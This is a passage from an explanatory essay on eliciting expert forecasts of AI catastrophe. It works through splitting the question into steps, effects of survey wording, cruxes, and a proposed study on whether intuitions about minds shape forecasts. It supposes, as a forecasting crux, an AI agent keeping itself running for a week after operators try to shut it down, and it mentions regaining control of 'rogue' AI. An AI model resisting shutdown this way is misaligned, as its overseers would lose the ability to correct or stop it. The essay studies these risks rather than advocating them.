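Maria's total is 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.2, or 1.8%. Paul's is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.2, or 14.4%, which is eight times hers because they differ on a single belief about machines.

A survey that collected only totals would produce an average of 8.1%, which neither Lena nor Omar believes. Publishing both totals would reveal their disagreement but not its source, because they could give the same totals for another reason.

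| Expert | Capable AI | Goal-directed, if capable | Catastrophe, if both | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maria | 90% | 10% | 20% | 1.8% |
| Paul | 90% | 80% | 20% | 14.4% |
| Lena | 90% | 50% | 4% | 1.8% |
| Omar | 90% | 50% | 32% | 14.4% |

Splitting the question can show which evidence would help resolve a disagreement. Lena and Omar agree about goals but disagree about whether people could stop a goal-directed machine from doing terrible harm, so research on safeguards might bring them closer together. That research would do little for Maria and Paul, who need evidence about whether capable systems pursue goals.

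It also works when experts disagree about several steps. If Paul raised his last step from 20% to 40%, his total would be 28.8%, or 16 times Maria's. Three of the four doublings in that gap come from the step about goals, and one comes from the step about the danger of goal-directed AI.

Splitting the question shows what Maria believes but not why. She may feel that mere matter can't want anything, or she may have studied how companies train AI systems and concluded that the systems are unlikely to develop goals.

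### What can go wrong with splitting

The formula leaves out catastrophes that don't involve a goal-directed AI, such as terrorists using an obedient one to design a virus. Suppose both experts think that if AI is capable but has no goals, the chance of catastrophe is 5%. This adds about 4 percentage points to Maria's total and about 1 to Paul's, bringing them to 5.9% and 15.3%. The gap shrinks from eightfold to less than threefold. Leaving out a route to catastrophe can therefore exaggerate a disagreement as well as underestimate the risk.

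Using many steps can also produce a total far lower than the expert believes. If she is nearly certain of each of ten steps but says 90% for each out of caution, the probabilities multiply to only 35%.

Questions about the later steps are also hard to answer. To give her 20%, Maria has to imagine being wrong about goals, in which case she might reasonably doubt some of her other beliefs. She and Paul may also mean different things by "goal-directed". If he counts a system that persists with an assigned task and she counts only one that chooses its own tasks, part of their dispute is about the definition.

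Researchers can also introduce an error when they combine the answers. If Maria's last step were 10% and Paul's 30%, their totals would be 0.9% and 21.6%, which average 11.3%. Averaging each step first and then multiplying would give 8.1%, because this method ignores that Paul, who expects goals, also expects them to be more dangerous than Maria does. Calculating each person's total before averaging is safer.

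### How much wording matters

Grace and colleagues randomly assigned different versions of some questions.

| What differed | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| Cause of extinction or similar disempowerment: "future AI advances", or "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" | Median 5%, mean 16.2% | Median 10%, mean 19.4% |
| When machines could outperform people: at all tasks, or in all occupations | Even chance by 2047 | Even chance by 2116 |
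| Years until an even chance of outperforming people at all tasks: people name the year for a given probability, or the probability for a given year | 17 years | 34 years |

The answers about extinction are inconsistent as a group. Extinction through losing control of AI is one kind of extinction caused by AI advances, so it can't be more likely than extinction from AI advances overall. Yet in both 2022 and 2023, the median answer was 10% for loss of control and 5% for AI advances overall. The gap between the medians looks large partly because people answer in round numbers. In 2023 the means differed by 3.2 points, with a plausible range from about 1 to 5.5.

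Folk theories of mind could explain why the phrase "inability to control" raised the estimates, because it may bring to mind a machine that resists. But naming any cause can make an outcome easier to imagine. Researchers could compare the phrase with an equally specific cause that involves no resisting machine, such as people using AI to make weapons. If that wording raised the estimates just as much, the effect would probably have nothing to do with folk theories of mind.

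The other two differences are large but have no obvious connection with minds. A job is more or less a set of tasks, yet the forecast dates for tasks and for occupations are 69 years apart. Grace and colleagues suggest several possible reasons, including that people had to consider truck drivers, surgeons and other specific jobs before answering about all occupations. That order may have changed their answers, which is another reason to be careful about splitting a question into parts.

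An even larger effect appeared in a 2023 study that Grace and colleagues cite. College graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed almost a millionfold depending on how they were asked. The much lower estimates came from people who had seen examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of dying from lightning, and answered in the form "1 in X". AI Impacts doubts that AI researchers' answers depend this much on how the question is asked, because someone who means one in a million would be more likely to write 0% or 1% than 5%. Also, the estimates of AI researchers who had thought a lot about the subject were similar to or somewhat higher than other researchers' estimates.

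Some critics would rather not ask for probabilities at all. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) argue in *What are AI researchers worried about?* that such questions hide how uncertain and varied researchers' views are. In mid-2024 they asked researchers, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Only 3% of the answers concerned existential risk and 4% alignment and control, compared with 10.6% for malicious use. One respondent wrote that they worried about what people do with much more "stupid" systems, rather than about AI going rogue as in films.

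This doesn't contradict the 5% median, because people can believe a disaster has a small chance of happening and still worry most about a more immediate problem. The open question avoids suggesting extinction to people, but it records only their first worry, so we can't tell whether those who left out rogue AI think machines will have no goals, expect humans to control them, or consider fake news more urgent.

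### Bringing sceptics and worried forecasters together

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people make predictions, has tried to find the sources of disagreement directly. Its 2022 tournament found that subject experts and generalist forecasters disagreed widely about AI risk. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes the institute's joint project between people who disagree, which brought together 22 people from both backgrounds in April and May 2023. Some were concerned about AI risk and others were sceptical.

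One tool for expert elicitation is the crux, a question whose answer would change someone's forecast. The Forecasting Research Institute gives the example of Eve, who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 3%. She thinks there is a 15% chance that a cyberattack will kill or injure at least a hundred people before 2030, but her forecast would stay at 3% whether or not it happened, so the question is useless as a crux for her, however alarming the attack would be.

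A better question for Maria and Paul might be whether, by the end of 2028, an AI agent will keep itself running for a week after its operators try to switch it off. Suppose Maria gives this a probability of 10% and Paul gives it 40%.

| | Forecast of catastrophe now | If the agent keeps running | If no agent does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maria | 1.8% | 9% | 1% |
| Paul | 14.4% | 18% | 12% |

If the crux event happens, the gap between Maria and Paul falls from eightfold to twofold. If it doesn't, the gap grows to twelvefold, because Maria becomes less worried and Paul hardly changes his mind. A good crux can therefore widen a disagreement when the evidence supports the view one person already holds.

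The disagreement in the actual project seems to have been partly about timing. *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (80,000 Hours, 2024) reports that even some sceptics saw a real chance of catastrophe within the next 1,000 years. So those sceptics can't have been relying on a feeling that a machine could never be dangerous, though they may have felt that a machine with aims of its own was a very long way off.

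The project had only 22 participants, so it can't show how common any of these views is among experts. Adversarial collaborations also don't reliably produce agreement. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of scholars who had taken part in one reported that someone's beliefs had shifted, 24% reported no shift, and 41% gave a more complicated answer.

### The surveys of 2026

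The institute now also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly surveys AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters (people with outstanding forecasting records). *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that roughly half of the variation in experts' forecasts across all questions came from disagreement between experts and the rest from each expert's own uncertainty, neither of which can be seen from an average alone.

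In May and June 2026, panelists estimated the chance of an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's population within five years. They answered once assuming slow AI progress up to 2030 and once assuming rapid progress. The median expert's forecast for 2100 was 2% with slow progress and 10% with rapid progress, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026).

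This splits the question at the capability step, where Maria and Paul agree. Experts evidently don't expect smarter machines to be safer overall, whatever they think about machines' motives. But the panel didn't ask them to assume either that AI would have goals or that it wouldn't, so the forecasts can't show how much that belief matters.

The panelists' written reasons point mostly to other sources of disagreement. Some expected smaller disasters to prompt protective rules before so many people died, a disagreement closer to the one between Lena and Omar. The median expert saw a 62% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050. Panelists most often expected this to come from cyberattacks or from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, such as a power grid, which can happen even if the AI has no desires.

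Other surveys from 2026 reveal less about the source of disagreement. Sandle (2026) reports in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of the AI researchers in a November survey favored slowing or stopping frontier development. People can want this because they fear AI's goals, its makers or a careless race between countries. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *AI and the Future of National Security*, experts considered whether operators could regain control of a "rogue" cyber AI, and 48% answered that it "depends entirely on implementation". They seem to have treated this as an engineering question, even though "rogue" suggests a machine with a will.

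Survey organizers can misread answers too. An early LEAP question asked what percentage of panelists would later choose "rapid progress" as the best description of AI in 2030. The average answer was 23%, which the Forecasting Research Institute first reported as the probability of rapid progress. It later corrected this, according to a note on its *Introducing LEAP*. The figure isn't a probability, because a panelist could be certain that 23% of the panel would choose that description.

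### A test of whether intuitions affect forecasts

None of these surveys tested whether experts' folk theories of mind predicted their forecasts. A study could do this in three stages.

First, experts would take tests of dualism and essentialism and answer questions about whether today's AI has goals. They should do this weeks before forecasting, so that they are less likely to make their answers and forecasts match. The questions about goals would help separate experts' views of AI from their general intuitions about minds.

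Next, the researchers would randomly vary the wording of the forecasting questions. They might ask in one version whether an AI agent will "want to stay on and defy its operators", and in the other whether it will "continue running after its operators try to shut it down". Both versions would use the same rule for deciding the outcome, such as whether the company publicly reports that the agent ran for at least a week.

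If the mental wording changed everyone's forecasts equally, it would be a problem for survey design but wouldn't explain why experts disagree. If it lowered the forecasts of strong dualists but not those of other experts, that would be good evidence that dualism affects forecasts. Experts who see AI as an agent might also give higher forecasts under both wordings. They would then have a real disagreement with their colleagues about what AI will do, which rewording the question wouldn't remove.

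The third stage is to score forecasts about the next year or two. A common measure is the Brier score:

(p − o)²

Here p is the forecast, and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. If an agent keeps running, Maria's 10% scores 0.81 and Paul's 40% scores 0.36. If none does, she scores 0.01 and he scores 0.16. One event is weak evidence of who forecasts better, because even if 40% is exactly right, Maria will get the better score 60% of the time. The researchers would need many questions, both about what AI can do and about whether it resists control.

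Some forecasts can be checked quickly. In spring 2026, LEAP panelists forecast the longest software task that AI would complete 80% of the time by the end of the year, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. The longest was then 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model reached 3 hours and 6 minutes before the survey closed.

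Forecasting scores may not separate the two camps if everyone makes the same mistake. According to You On AI's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, a follow-up to the 2022 tournament found that both experts and superforecasters had greatly underestimated near-term progress. Superforecasters had given only a 9.7% chance to benchmark results that were later achieved.

The study would also have to be large. In LEAP, 264 experts and superforecasters answered both the first and eighth surveys. Splitting that many people between two wordings would give an 80% chance of detecting an effect of about d = 0.35. To show that wording affects dualists more than others, the effects on the two groups would have to differ by about 0.7, even if dualists made up half of the panel. A survey as large as that of Grace and colleagues could detect a difference of about 0.2 between the groups. Researchers with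 smaller panels could improve their chances of detecting an effect by varying the wording from question to question for each person.

### Why researchers shouldn't correct for "bias" yet

Suppose the study finds that dualists put the chance of catastrophe five percentage points lower than other experts do. The gap doesn't show who is wrong, so it gives no basis for choosing how to correct the forecasts. If half of the panel are dualists and the average forecast is 8%, you could remove the gap by raising the dualists' forecasts five points, which makes the average 10.5%, or by lowering everyone else's five points, which makes it 5.5%.

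When dualists and other experts give different forecasts, we can't tell which group's forecasts to adjust without checking them against something already known. Calling the dualists biased assumes that the other experts' forecasts are accurate, which the survey was supposed to help find out.

Researchers could use scored forecasts to decide how much weight to give experts' answers to short-range questions. If dualists repeatedly underestimated the chance that AI agents would resist shutdown, researchers would have a reason to adjust the dualists' next forecasts of the same kind. Extending that adjustment to forecasts of a catastrophe by 2100 would be much harder to justify, because an expert may be wrong about how agents will behave next year but right that people will learn to control them.

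In the meantime, researchers can publish each expert's estimate for every step along with the total, define "goal-directed" by what a system does, and report the results for each wording separately. A reader who thinks Maria is wrong about goals can then replace her 10% with another figure and see how much the total changes.
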